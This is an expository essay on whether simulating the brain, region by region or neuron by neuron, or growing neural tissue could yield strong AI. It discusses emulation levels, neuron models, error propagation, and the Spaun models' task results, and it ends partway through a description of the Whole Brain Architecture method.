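# Simulating the Mind and Engineering Living Tissue as Routes to Strong AI: How Far Each Has Come

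## What do strong AI, mind simulation and synthetic biology mean?

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that equals the human mind. In most current work towards it, engineers build a large software network and adjust its numerical settings using huge amounts of data, mostly text and images, until it gives good answers. The network's units are called "neurons" and are loosely based on biological ones, but engineers don't copy the wiring from a brain.

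Two other proposals do start from biology. The first is to simulate human thinking, or the brain that does it, closely enough that the simulation thinks too. The second is to use synthetic biology to build a thinking system out of engineered molecules, engineered cells or neurons grown in a dish.

### Two senses of strong AI

"Strong AI" has two senses. It can mean a machine that can do any job a person can, which is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It can also mean a machine that really has a mind. Suppose a hospital pharmacy installs a machine that checks prescriptions, phones doctors about doses and calms a frightened customer as well as a good pharmacist would. If it can also do the accounts, teach chemistry and do every other job a person can, it is strong AI in the first sense. That ability doesn't settle whether it understands what the customer said or feels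 anything when she cries. If it does, it is also strong AI in the second sense.

The second sense is closer to what the philosopher John Searle meant by strong AI. In *Can Computers Think?* he describes it as the view that "the mind is to the brain, as the program is to the computer hardware". On this view, anything that runs the right program has a mind, whatever it is made of. Searle's example is a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills. He named the view to attack it, arguing that no program is enough by itself to produce a mind. His "strong AI" is a thesis about programs, but many people now use the phrase for any machine with a mind, which could include one made of living cells.

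*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an Oxford roadmap for copying a brain into software, lists the two senses as separate tests of success. A copy passes the first if it can fill a human social role, for example by doing every task in a normally human job, and the second if it is conscious in the way a person is. Sandberg and Bostrom think the first requires no strong metaphysical assumption, while the second assumes that the same mental state can arise in different physical materials. They set both tests aside as poorly understood and hard to make measurable. That seems fair for consciousness, but ability is easier to measure, since one can give the machine the job and inspect the work.

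### Levels at which one can model a mind

Anyone who models a mind has to choose the model's parts, for example when modeling a person who sees "4 + 3" on a card and says "seven".

One could model the mental steps with a program that reads the digits into a short-term memory, looks up a stored fact and sends the answer to speech, with each step taking a set time. A cognitive architecture is a program that fixes such memories, rules and timings for all human tasks. One could instead model brain regions, with one component for the visual areas, another for whichever regions hold the digits in mind and another for the control of speech. Each component in a region-level model has a stated function and stated connections. A model of single neurons consists of a great many units that exchange pulses, none of them labelled "memory" or "speech". At a finer level, a model can follow the molecules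 inside each neuron.

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the same ladder into eleven levels, from the modules of classic AI at the top down to quantum interactions. Simulating a brain near the top takes little computing power, but the modeller has to know what each region does and how, which neuroscientists mostly don't know yet. Near the bottom, the basic physics is well understood, but the simulation needs so much computing power and so many measurements that it may be impossible. The middle levels are attractive because they require less theory. With a complete list of the brain's parts, their connections and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, the modeller could in principle simulate the whole brain without knowing how it does arithmetic.

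Emulating a brain works only if details below some level do not matter. Software that emulates an old games console reproduces how the chips processed bits and ignores the electrons, because the behaviour of single electrons does not affect the bits. Physicists call this scale separation. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that it occurs in the brain somewhere between the level of atoms and that of whole regions, and they concede that emulating a brain is infeasible without it.

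In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most support went to a cut-off at levels four to six, which run from spiking neurons down to the concentrations of chemicals within parts of a neuron. Two participants were more hopeful about higher levels, and two thought that elements from the level of protein complexes might be necessary at first. The poll shows little more than the opinions of the invited experts. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, still list the cut-off as unresolved and say that only experiment can settle it.

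### Neurons, spikes, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. At rest, the voltage between the inside and outside of its membrane is some tens of millivolts below zero. Signals from other neurons push this voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, which Naud and Gerstner put at around −55 to −50 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels down the cell's output fibre. Spikes are all-or-nothing, and one neuron's spikes look nearly alike, so the information lies in whether and when they occur.

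At the end of the fibre, the spike reaches synapses, the contacts through which one neuron acts on the next, usually by releasing a chemical. Excitatory synapses make the next neuron more likely to fire, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely to.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices, usually with an electron microscope. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The connectome of the adult fruit fly's central brain contains more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections.

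Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopy reveals very little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires. So a modeller who has a wiring map made this way still needs a rule for what each neuron does with its inputs.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The most common simple rule treats the neuron as a point, with no branches and no length. Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, in *Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook, start from this model, and the section *Integrate-And-Fire Models* derives it from an elementary circuit. The membrane stores charge, as a capacitor does, and some of the charge leaks away through a resistor. That gives

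$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here *u* is the voltage and *u*<sub>rest</sub> is its resting value. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. The second is the input, which is a current *I* times the membrane's resistance *R*, in millivolts. The time constant τ determines how fast the voltage responds to input and how fast the effect of that input fades. The equation produces no spikes by itself, so the model adds a rule. When *u* reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage jumps to a reset value, from which it again follows the equation.

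*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a fruit fly brain model built from the fly's connectome. The model's neurons rest at −52 millivolts, fire at −45 and reset to −52, with a membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds. If a neuron receives a steady input of 40 millivolts and the simulation advances one millisecond at a time, its voltage changes at each step by one twentieth of the difference between the input and the leak.

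| Time (ms) | Input minus leak (mV) | Change (mV) | Voltage (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | −52.0 |
| 1 | 40 − 0 | +2.0 | −50.0 |
| 2 | 40 − 2.0 | +1.9 | −48.1 |
| 3 | 40 − 3.9 | +1.8 | −46.3 |
| 4 | 40 − 5.7 | +1.7 | −44.6: spike, then reset to −52 |

After the spike, the fly model holds the voltage still for 2.2 milliseconds before it can rise again. A steady input of 5 millivolts would never produce a spike, because the voltage would level off at −47, below the threshold. If the 40-millivolt input stopped after two milliseconds, the voltage would fall from −48.1 to −48.3 in the next step and keep falling towards rest. Because of this leak, inputs have to arrive close together to have much effect.

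In the fly model the input comes from other neurons. Each spike that arrives at an excitatory synapse adds 0.275 millivolts to the input term, each spike at an inhibitory synapse subtracts the same amount, and the effect fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. About 145 excitatory synapses would have to be active at once to supply the 40 millivolts of the example, even for an instant.

### Simulation and emulation

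Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, distinguish simulation from emulation, though people often use the words interchangeably. A simulation produces the same outputs as the system it models when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but it need not use the same internal process. An emulation produces those outputs through the same internal causes and effects as the system, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The mind simulation route to strong AI includes models of both kinds.

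Their example is a language model, a program that learns to produce text, trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so if someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

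Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction a mathematical form. Let a system have an internal state *x*, which changes at each moment according to a rule *f* and its input *I*, and let it produce an output *O* from that state:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the original's. It emulates the first if its update rule is also *f* once the states of the two systems are matched up. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until the outputs no longer agree. The brain is very plausibly chaotic, so, as they admit, no model could pass the strict test. They suggest a softer one, in which the model's error only has to be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

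Whether a model counts as an emulation depends on the chosen level. A network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with the right wiring could count as an emulation at the level of spikes but not at the level of ion channels, the pores that let charge through the membrane. The diary example is about copying a particular person, which AGI doesn't require. A program that could do every human job would be AGI even if nothing inside it resembled a brain, so the distinction matters more for deciding whether a model has a mind and how far to trust it in situations where it hasn't been tested.

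To decide when a brain model deserves the name emulation at all, the project sets a minimum. A web edition, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives five requirements:

- The model covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate connectome, at the level of synapses, constrains its wiring.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least point neurons.
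- It runs on the timescale of spikes.

A model that meets all five requirements is only a candidate, and how faithful it is to the animal has to be measured separately. The requirements also leave out plasticity, the lasting change in connections that underlies learning, and neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that alters how whole groups of neurons respond, although Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on both. A minimal emulation of a human brain might therefore be unable to learn anything, and a machine like that would hardly be AGI.

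The two editions define "whole brain" differently. The report requires a model to include at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons, while the web edition requires 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. Shiu and colleagues modelled 127,400 neurons, about 91 percent of the roughly 140,000 that the web edition gives for an adult fly, so their model meets only the report's definition. From here on, "whole brain" refers to the 90 percent threshold, which fits Shiu and colleagues' own references to the entire fly brain.

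### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biology is the engineering of living things and their components. Its practitioners design DNA, proteins or whole cells to do things they don't do in nature. A typical product is a microbe that makes a drug. Most of the work has nothing to do with thinking, but two branches matter for strong AI.

The first designs molecules and cells that compute. A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a product, usually a protein, and some proteins switch other genes on or off. Engineers can therefore connect genes into a gene circuit that performs logical operations. For example, a gene for a glowing protein might need two switch proteins to turn on, one that the cell makes only when a certain sugar is present and another that it makes only when a certain drug is present. The cell then glows only when both the sugar and the drug are present, which is the logical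 operation AND. Two genes that each switch the other off can store one bit of memory, because whichever is on keeps the other off. Other researchers build similar logic without cells, using strands of DNA in a test tube.

The second branch grows neural tissue. Researchers turn stem cells into neurons and either spread them over a plate of electrodes or let them develop into a brain organoid, a small three-dimensional cluster of neural tissue. Through the electrodes they send signals in and read spikes out. This is synthetic biology only in a broad sense, because researchers choose the cells, growing conditions and signals but don't design the logic, and the neurons form their own connections. Researchers also don't need equations for the neuron, because they use real ones. However, they have less access to living tissue than to a simulation. A computer can record every voltage in a model,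 save its state and run it again from the same point, which nobody can do with a dish of living cells.

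## Why might modelling the mind region by region produce strong AI?

The basic idea is that if someone modelled every part of the brain well enough and connected the models correctly, the result would be able to do what a brain can do. "Strong AI" in this section means AGI, so the question is about ability and not about consciousness. The argument has four premises:

1. The human brain is a working general intelligence.
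2. Its abilities come from how its parts process signals.
3. Researchers can model the processing in each part.
4. Models of all the parts, connected as the parts are, will have the abilities of the whole.

If all four are true, the connected models would be AGI. The argument has three main versions, which differ mostly in what the modeller has to know.

### Three versions of the argument

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and forecaster, wants to work out what each brain region does and then write software that does the same. In a talk printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he recommends the brain as a source for the software of intelligence because engineers can examine it and it already has the qualities they want. He counts several hundred specialised regions, each with its own way of processing information. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he argues that the software doesn't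 have to copy their neurons, because an algorithm can do the same job as a large cluster of neurons, often with much less computing. The modeller therefore has to know the function of every region but not every connection.

Kurzweil thinks this knowledge is within reach partly because the genome is small. He estimates that it holds 23 million bytes of useful content once repeated sequences are removed, and that listing the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about a million times as much data. The genome must instead encode a procedure for building a partly random brain, which experience then organises. Kurzweil (2006) gives the example of the cerebellum, which handles skilled movement. By his account, a few thousand bytes describe four types of neuron and how they connect, and the growing brain repeats this pattern ten billion times with small random variations.

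This is a good reason to think that the brain's design is simpler than its wiring, but a simple design can still be hard to find. Kurzweil compares the brain to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate picture that a very short formula generates. Neuroscientists are roughly in the position of someone who has only the picture and must work out the formula, which is much harder than drawing the picture from the formula.

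Yamakawa's version requires less knowledge. An AGI would probably combine many learning mechanisms, and Yamakawa (2021) points out in *The whole brain architecture approach* that the number of possible combinations is enormous. If a system has 50 modules and any module could send signals to any other, there are 2,450 possible one-way links. Each link is either present or absent, so the number of possible wiring diagrams has 738 digits. Copying the brain's layout reduces this to one diagram. Engineers still have to choose a mechanism for each module, but they can test many of those choices one module at a time.

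This approach assumes, as Yamakawa states, that several machine-learning devices, each with a well-defined function, can together do what the brain does. The modeller needs the anatomy and a plausible guess about each part's function, and training supplies much of the rest. The finished system doesn't have to match the brain closely, because the modeller uses the brain to narrow the search for a workable design.

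Sandberg and Bostrom want to copy the brain's structure without first understanding its function. Their parts are neurons or pieces of neurons, so for them the third premise concerns how well a neuron can be modelled. The modeller has to know how the parts connect and respond to signals, but not why they are organised that way. For example, according to one theory, rhythmic firing binds separate features into one concept. If the rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their networks, a correct copy would produce it even if the modeller didn't know the theory.

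They concede that the modeller needs some understanding of function, to decide which data matter and to check whether the copy works. For AGI, the copy would have to be what they call a "species generic" emulation, one that shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people do.

### Do the premises hold?

People do every human job, but rarely with the brain alone, so the brain by itself may not be a safe example of general intelligence. Dawson (2010), in *From Bricks to Brains*, describes a navigator who needs a ship's speed and knows how far it has travelled in a given time. She could do the algebra and unit conversions in her head, or she could mark the time and distance on two printed scales, draw a straight line through the marks and read the speed where the line crosses a third scale. The chart replaces much of the mental calculation. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Dawson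 quotes, concludes that what we call the mind is the brain plus such external supports.

If Clark is right, a model of a brain with nothing attached might be unable to do many human jobs. That doesn't weaken the argument much, because researchers could give the model the same charts, notebooks and colleagues. But it would need senses and some way to act. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that accurate behaviour requires simulating the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body.

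There is good evidence that particular abilities depend on particular parts of the brain. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they can't see an object, yet they can point to it, a condition called blindsight. Dawson explains it by two partly separate pathways, one that produces conscious perception and another that guides movement. The damage severely impairs the perception pathway but leaves much of the movement pathway working. A 1986 experiment he describes found a similar split in healthy people. While each subject was reaching for a target, the experimenters moved it, but only during a jump of the subject's eyes. The subjects didn't notice the move, but their hands changed course to reach the target.

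These results show that the brain has parts with different jobs, but not that the signals between neurons are all that matters, because hormones and other chemicals also affect what the parts do. The argument also assumes that a computer can calculate whatever the parts do, or at least everything that affects behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom list this as an assumption and suggest that attempts at emulation could test it.

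It is more doubtful whether researchers can model each part's processing, though they have had some success. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil describes a model by the engineer Lloyd Watts that covers about fifteen regions of the human auditory system. Watts gave it the kinds of tests psychologists use on human hearing, and its results were very similar to those of humans. The model could, for instance, pick out a voice coming from one place, which helped a speech recogniser work despite background noise. By 2006 Kurzweil could also cite a cerebellum model whose results on skill-learning tests were close to those of humans. He acknowledged that such matches don't prove the models are perfect.

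The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, are another good case. They help to select actions, and a method from machine learning called temporal-difference learning describes part of what they do. The learner keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward to expect from each situation. After each step it calculates an error:

$$\delta = r + V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

Here *r* is any reward received on that step. (The full version also discounts later rewards.) Suppose a tennis player has a 50 percent chance of winning the point before she tosses the ball to serve, and a good toss raises it to 60 percent. The error is +0.1, so she raises her estimate of her chances before the toss and becomes more likely to repeat that toss. In Yamakawa's diagram, the chemical dopamine carries this error signal, and one part of the basal ganglia calculates the value of each action. The neuroscientist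 Terrence Sejnowski points out in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned by the same method.

Researchers could check these models because they knew what to measure, whether that was how well a listener picks out a voice, how fast someone learns a movement or how much reward an animal gets. It is much less clear what to measure in a region that helps someone plan a career. Zanichelli and colleagues add that recordings of ordinary brain activity often aren't enough to determine a model's parameters, so two models could fit the same recordings and behave differently in a new situation. To tell them apart, researchers have to stimulate or silence chosen neurons and see what changes.

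Modelling the brain region by region has been harder than Kurzweil expected. In *The Singularity*, a talk from about 2001, he called it conservative to expect complete mathematical models of every region within thirty years. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, he expected a detailed model of the brain within twenty-five years, or by about 2027. O'Keefe (2013) asked him in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* when a functioning artificial brain would be possible, and he said 2029, as he had before. In 2021, about two-thirds of the way through the thirty years, Yamakawa wrote that neuroscientists had described the operating principles of only a few regions.

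### How errors combine

If every model were perfect, the fourth premise would be almost trivially true, because parts that always respond exactly as the originals do, and are connected in the same way, must behave together as the originals do. Real models have errors, so whether the premise holds depends on how those errors combine.

Suppose that someone builds 50 regional models, and that each gives the output of the real region on 98 percent of occasions. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 50 are right on a given occasion is

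$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

The figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the faithfulness of 50 regional models in this way. The result depends heavily on the number of regions and on how good each model is:

| Number of regions | All right, if each is right 98% of the time | All right, if each is right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 74% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 36% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 74% |

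Kurzweil counts several hundred regions, so the bottom row is closest to his case. A model of hearing that passes its tests 98 percent of the time would be impressive, but in a brain made of 300 such models, at least one would almost always be wrong.

The errors probably wouldn't be independent. If all 50 models leave out the same chemical signal, they may all go wrong on the same occasions, and the probability that all are right could be as high as 98 percent. That probability would be zero if the errors never coincided. Not every error matters, however. Real neurons are noisy, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that brains work despite the noise. A model can be wrong about exactly when a neuron fires and still produce the right word.

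Feedback between regions can shrink an error or make it grow. If each pass around a loop adds one unit of new error and half of the existing error survives, the total never goes above two units. If the loop instead amplifies the existing error by 10 percent on each pass, the total is about 57 units after twenty passes. Reaching for a cup is a loop of the first kind, because a person who sees their hand going astray corrects it. A loop of the second kind might arise if a faulty memory model passed a wrong fact to a planning model, which then searched memory for more facts like it.

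Learning can either compensate for errors in the region models or make their effects worse. Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* that a neural network can reach well over 90 percent accuracy even when only 60 percent of its training examples are labelled correctly, because random mistakes cancel out. Similarly, a region model that learns might adjust to its neighbours' random errors. But consistent errors don't cancel out. If the basal ganglia model always miscalculates reward in the same direction, learning will train the whole system to pursue the wrong things.

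Kurzweil makes another point, about programs built from hand-written rules, that also applies here. A set of *n* rules has 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 subsets, and the rules in any of them might interact badly. Fifty regions have about 1.1 quadrillion such combinations, and testing each region alone covers only 50 of them. Most combinations would be harmless, but the modeller couldn't know in advance which ones.

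Yamakawa's version handles these problems best, because developers can train the modules together until the whole system does its tasks. But the more the system's abilities come from training, the less reason there is to credit the brain's layout for them. Yamakawa expects such software to become less like the brain as development continues, and wants developers to keep checking it against the anatomy.

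### Objections and replies

One objection is that the brain doesn't divide neatly into regions. In Yamakawa's scheme, a "circuit" can be the primary visual cortex, the entire visual cortex or a loop that runs through the cortex and the basal ganglia, and circuits can overlap. Modellers can also draw several competing diagrams of what the same circuit does. Yamakawa answers this by setting a smallest unit, a group of neurons of the same type in the same place, and building larger circuits from these. A modeller only needs a division that works, and there may be several. This is a reasonable reply, but the modeller still has to decide which function to assign to each piece. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly avoid the problem by modelling neurons, which have clearer boundaries than functions do.

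Nobody knows how much detail a model needs. Besides neurons and synapses, Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the direct electrical contacts between some neurons among the things that might matter. Small details can have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed. Kurzweil would reply that a model of a region's function can leave most of this out, but one has to know the function first to tell what is safe to omit.

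Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to learn which details a faithful model needs. This seems the right approach, although a detail that makes no difference in a fly might still matter in a person.

An adult brain is also the product of decades of growth and experience, so a correct model of a newborn's brain couldn't do an adult's job. Kurzweil accepts that the machine would need an education, but he thinks it could complete twenty years of it in a few weeks or days and then pass on what it had learned to other machines. That speed might be possible for reading, but not for conversation or practice with real objects, unless the teachers and objects were simulated too. The learning rules would also have to be right, which is harder than reproducing an adult's behaviour at one moment. Copying an adult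 brain avoids the education, but the scan has to capture the strengths of the synapses, which store much of the adult's experience.

A more general objection comes from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, who argued that analysing a circuit is harder than composing one. In his book *Vehicles* (1984), he imagines a small cart with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each back wheel. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the wheel nearer a lamp turns faster and the cart swerves away. If the wires cross, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up. An observer might call the first cart frightened and the second aggressive. Anyone can design such a cart in a few minutes, but working out the wiring from the behaviour alone takes much longer, and gets harder as the carts become more complicated.

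Hans Moravec, a roboticist, applies the rule to AI in an essay on Edge. He expects researchers may be able to simulate whole animal nervous systems within decades, and that this will help neurobiology a great deal. But he doesn't think this approach will be the first to reach human-level intelligence. Researchers who don't understand a simulated circuit will have little idea how to change it, simulating in fine detail takes a lot of computing power, and ethical problems will slow the work as the simulations approach human scale. He prefers to build robots and improve them in stages, roughly as evolution improved the vertebrates, with commercial success determining which designs survive.

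Braitenberg's rule is most damaging to Kurzweil's version, which requires analysing every region. Copying avoids most of the analysis, but Moravec's points about cost and changing the design still apply. Yamakawa's engineers build their modules with anatomy as a guide, so they have much less to analyse.

Shalizi offers a more hopeful reading of the rule in *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, a review of Braitenberg's book. He takes it to suggest that nature's methods may not be impossibly complicated. If simple machines look mysterious from outside, perhaps the brain is simpler than it looks, though that wouldn't make it any faster to analyse.

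Kurzweil now relies less on analysis. In his 2024 book, he still expects human-level AI by 2029, but he attributes the most spectacular recent advances to many-layered neural networks trained on data. He writes that one of their main advantages is that they let people "solve problems without understanding them".

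## What have models built region by region achieved?

The best-known model of this kind is Spaun, which takes pictures of digits as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm. Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada built Spaun and described it in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues, 2012). It has 2.5 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, divided among about twenty brain areas. Other groups had already simulated far more neurons, in one case 100 billion, but those simulations didn't perform a range of tasks as Spaun does.

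### How Spaun remembers a list

Suppose Spaun has to remember the list 3, 2, 4 and write it down. The experimenter first shows it an "A" and a "3", the code for this task. The experimenter then shows it each digit in the list for 150 milliseconds, with a blank in between, and finally a question mark.

1. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so it enters the model as 784 numbers. The visual areas compress these to 50 numbers that describe the shape.
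2. Another area converts the shape into a concept, such as TWO, which is the same however the 2 was drawn.
3. The model ties the concept to its position in the list and adds the result to working memory, in areas that stand for the prefrontal and parietal cortex.
4. A model of the basal ganglia selects the next action. While digits are arriving, it opens the route from vision to memory. When the question mark appears, it opens the route from memory to the motor areas.
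5. The motor areas expand each remembered concept into a path for the pen, and then into the forces at the joints that move the arm. The arm has mass, length and inertia, so the model has to control it as a physical object.

Every concept is a list of numbers, or vector. In step 3 the model combines the vector for a digit with the vector for its position through an operation called circular convolution, written ⊗:

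$$(a \otimes b)_k = \sum_j a_j\, b_{k-j}$$

The index *k* − *j* wraps round at the end of the list, so the result is as long as *a* and *b* were. After three digits, working memory contains a single vector:

$$M = P_1 \otimes \text{THREE} + P_2 \otimes \text{TWO} + P_3 \otimes \text{FOUR}$$

To recall the second digit, the model undoes the combination with *P*<sub>2</sub>. That gives TWO plus noise from the other two items, and the model matches the result to the nearest movement it knows. A longer list adds more noise, which is one reason Spaun makes more mistakes on long lists.

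### How a group of neurons holds a vector

Spaun's neurons only exchange spikes, so the model needs a way to represent vectors in spikes. The supplement to *A large-scale model of the functioning brain* explains the method, called the Neural Engineering Framework. Each neuron has a preferred direction and fires fastest when the vector points that way. Neurons in the motor cortex behave like this, with each one firing most for movements in a particular direction. The activity of neuron *i* is

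$$a_i = G_i\left[\alpha_i\,(e_i \cdot x) + J_i\right]$$

Here *x* is the vector, *e*<sub>i</sub> is the neuron's preferred direction, α<sub>i</sub> is its sensitivity and *J*<sub>i</sub> is a constant background current. The expression in brackets is the total current into the neuron, and *G*<sub>i</sub> is the neuron model that turns it into spikes. To read the vector back, one multiplies each neuron's activity by a decoding weight *d*<sub>i</sub> and adds the results.

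The simplest case is two idealised neurons representing a single number, *x*, between −1 and 1. As *x* rises, the first fires faster, at 50 + 50*x* times a second, and the second fires more slowly, at 50 − 50*x*. If *x* is 0.2, they fire at 60 and 40. Multiplying these rates by decoding weights of 0.01 and −0.01 and adding the results gives an estimate of 0.60 − 0.40, or 0.2, which matches *x*. Real neurons don't respond linearly, and their spikes are noisy, so a good estimate needs many neurons. Software finds the decoding weights that minimise the average squared error.

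The same method determines the connections between groups of neurons. To pass a vector from one group to another, the software multiplies each sending neuron's decoding weight by the receiving neuron's sensitivity and preferred direction. To pass on the square of a number, it finds decoding weights that return the square. In the talk *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith (2023) compares the framework to a compiler because it translates a function the modeller specifies into a network of spiking neurons.

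This method makes Spaun possible, but it means the modellers built in most of its abilities. According to the supplement, the optimisation replaces learning and isn't biologically plausible by itself. A spike-based learning rule could produce the same parts with much more computation, but it needs an error signal. Nobody knows how the brain would generate and direct such signals for a structure as complex as Spaun.

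### What Spaun can do

The same model does eight tasks without any changes between them. Eliasmith and colleagues and their supplement report these results:

| Task | What Spaun has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copy a handwritten digit in the same style | Example drawings, no score |
| Recognition | Write the digit it sees in its own handwriting | 94% correct on new digits |
| Learning from reward | Find the best of three options | Switches when the best option changes |
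| List memory | Write down a list of digits | Errors much like people's |
| Counting | Start at 3, count up 2 and write 5 | About 0.42 seconds per count |
| Questions | Say what is third in a list, or where the 8 is | No human data to compare |
| Finding a variable | Given 0074 → 74 and 0024 → 24, complete 0014 | Answers in about 0.15 seconds |
| Reasoning | Complete 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? | 75% correct |

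The list memory result is the most convincing, because Spaun's errors resemble people's. Both remember the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle. For 17 of the 22 positions in lists of four to seven items, the average human score lay within the 95 percent confidence interval of 40 runs of the model. The modellers took the synaptic time constants from measurements of real neurons and didn't adjust them to fit the behaviour.

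The model also counts at a speed within the human range of about 0.34 seconds per count, give or take 0.14. Its times vary less than people's.

The comparison for recognition is looser because people's score of about 98 percent comes from a different set of handwritten digits. Only the copying and recognition tasks use randomly chosen handwriting. If the list task used it too, and each digit had an independent 94 percent chance of being read correctly, Spaun would read all five digits of a list correctly about 73 percent of the time. Its memory might still be as good as a person's, but the whole system would do worse.

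For reasoning, Eliasmith and colleagues give a score of 88 percent, close to the human average of 89. That figure involves an adjustment. People taking Raven's Progressive Matrices, the intelligence test on which the task is based, choose from eight possible answers, while Spaun has to produce its own. The modellers therefore assume that, whenever Spaun was wrong, it would have narrowed the eight options to two and guessed between them:

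$$75\% + 25\% \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 88\%$$

If it had guessed among all eight, the score would have been about 78 percent. The human figure also comes from only the five of the test's 36 matrices that need this kind of rule.

Spaun solves these problems partly because the modellers built its number concepts in sequence. TWO is ONE ⊗ ADD-ONE, and THREE is TWO ⊗ ADD-ONE. When Spaun compares neighbouring digits in 1 2 3 and 5 6 7, it recovers something close to ADD-ONE, averages it over the examples and applies it to 4. It can work out which rule fits the examples, including for patterns it has never seen. But the modellers supplied the number line, so the result doesn't show that such a network could discover counting for itself.

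Spaun's neurons also fire faster and more regularly than real ones. The model takes some shortcuts too. In the visual system, for example, only the highest area uses spiking neurons, because adding the others would have required 250,000 more neurons than the available computers could handle. Even so, a four-second trial took about ten hours to compute.

### Spaun 2.0 and later models

*Spaun 2.0*, a doctoral thesis from the same group (Choo, 2018), describes a larger version with about 6.6 million neurons and 12 tasks. The model is more accurate than the original on the list memory task and on the two tasks that require finding a rule. It can also process colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, adjust to unfamiliar forces on its arm and follow general instructions. Eliasmith gives figures of 6.3 million neurons and 20 billion connections, and says the model sorts images into a thousand categories,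 though less well than the best non-spiking networks.

Following instructions is the most important addition for AGI, because it lets an experimenter set a task that the modellers didn't specifically prepare, such as writing an 8 on seeing a police car. In one demonstration, Spaun 2.0 remembers a list, adds three to every digit, writes out the new list and then answers a question about it. In another, it infers from examples that the rule is to add two, and applies that rule to a new list. Choo and Eliasmith had already built a smaller model, with 318,870 neurons, that could memorise rules about which button to press (*General Instruction Following in a Large-Scale Biologically Plausible Brain Model*, 2013).

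Every instruction must still use a small vocabulary of symbols, and every step must be an operation the model already has. It can combine "add" and "find the second item" in an order nobody planned, but it can't learn to multiply from an explanation of multiplication. Eliasmith says the overall architecture has hardly changed since the original, though some parts are bigger or more sophisticated.

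The group has also added biological detail. In *BioSpaun*, Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo (2016) used neurons with several compartments and realistic electrical properties, and found that the model could still recognise digits, remember lists and count. This is some evidence that these tasks don't depend on the finer detail, although it would be surprising if they did, since the modellers specified the functions before choosing the neurons. The added detail also let them simulate a drug that blocks sodium channels, which point neurons don't have.

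Since Spaun 2.0, the group seems to have worked more on separate models of particular abilities than on a bigger Spaun. *Semantic map learning and externalization in an embodied neural agent* describes a simulated agent that walks on two legs along a virtual beach, learns where objects are and later points to them. Like the people who did the same task, it is more accurate when it is more confident. In *A neural model of short-term and intermediate-term memory*, Chouinard and Eliasmith (2026) add a kind of memory that forms quickly through temporary changes in synapses. Both models cover functions that a general system would need, but combining them with everything in Spaun would be another large project.

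### The Whole Brain Architecture method

Spaun's modellers used existing research to choose a function for each brain area. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit that Yamakawa chairs, wants to turn this choice into a standard procedure so that programmers who know little neuroscience can build brain-like software. Yamakawa divides the design into two diagrams.

The first diagram shows the anatomy. Its nodes are groups of neurons and its arrows are the bundles of fibres between them, with details such as the number of cells and the chemical they release. It does not show what the groups do. Because the human data are incomplete, the diagram uses them mainly for the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) and uses data from monkeys and rodents for much of the rest.

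The second is the hypothetical component diagram. It looks like a software plan, in which each component has a job and each arrow has a meaning, such as "expected reward". The diagram has to match the anatomy, so a component can't receive a signal unless there is a connection to carry it.

A three-step procedure connects the two:

1. The designer collects the anatomy of a region, decides what the region as a whole does, and checks that at least one component diagram could do it.
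2. The designer breaks that function into smaller ones in as many ways as possible, while keeping to the anatomical connections.
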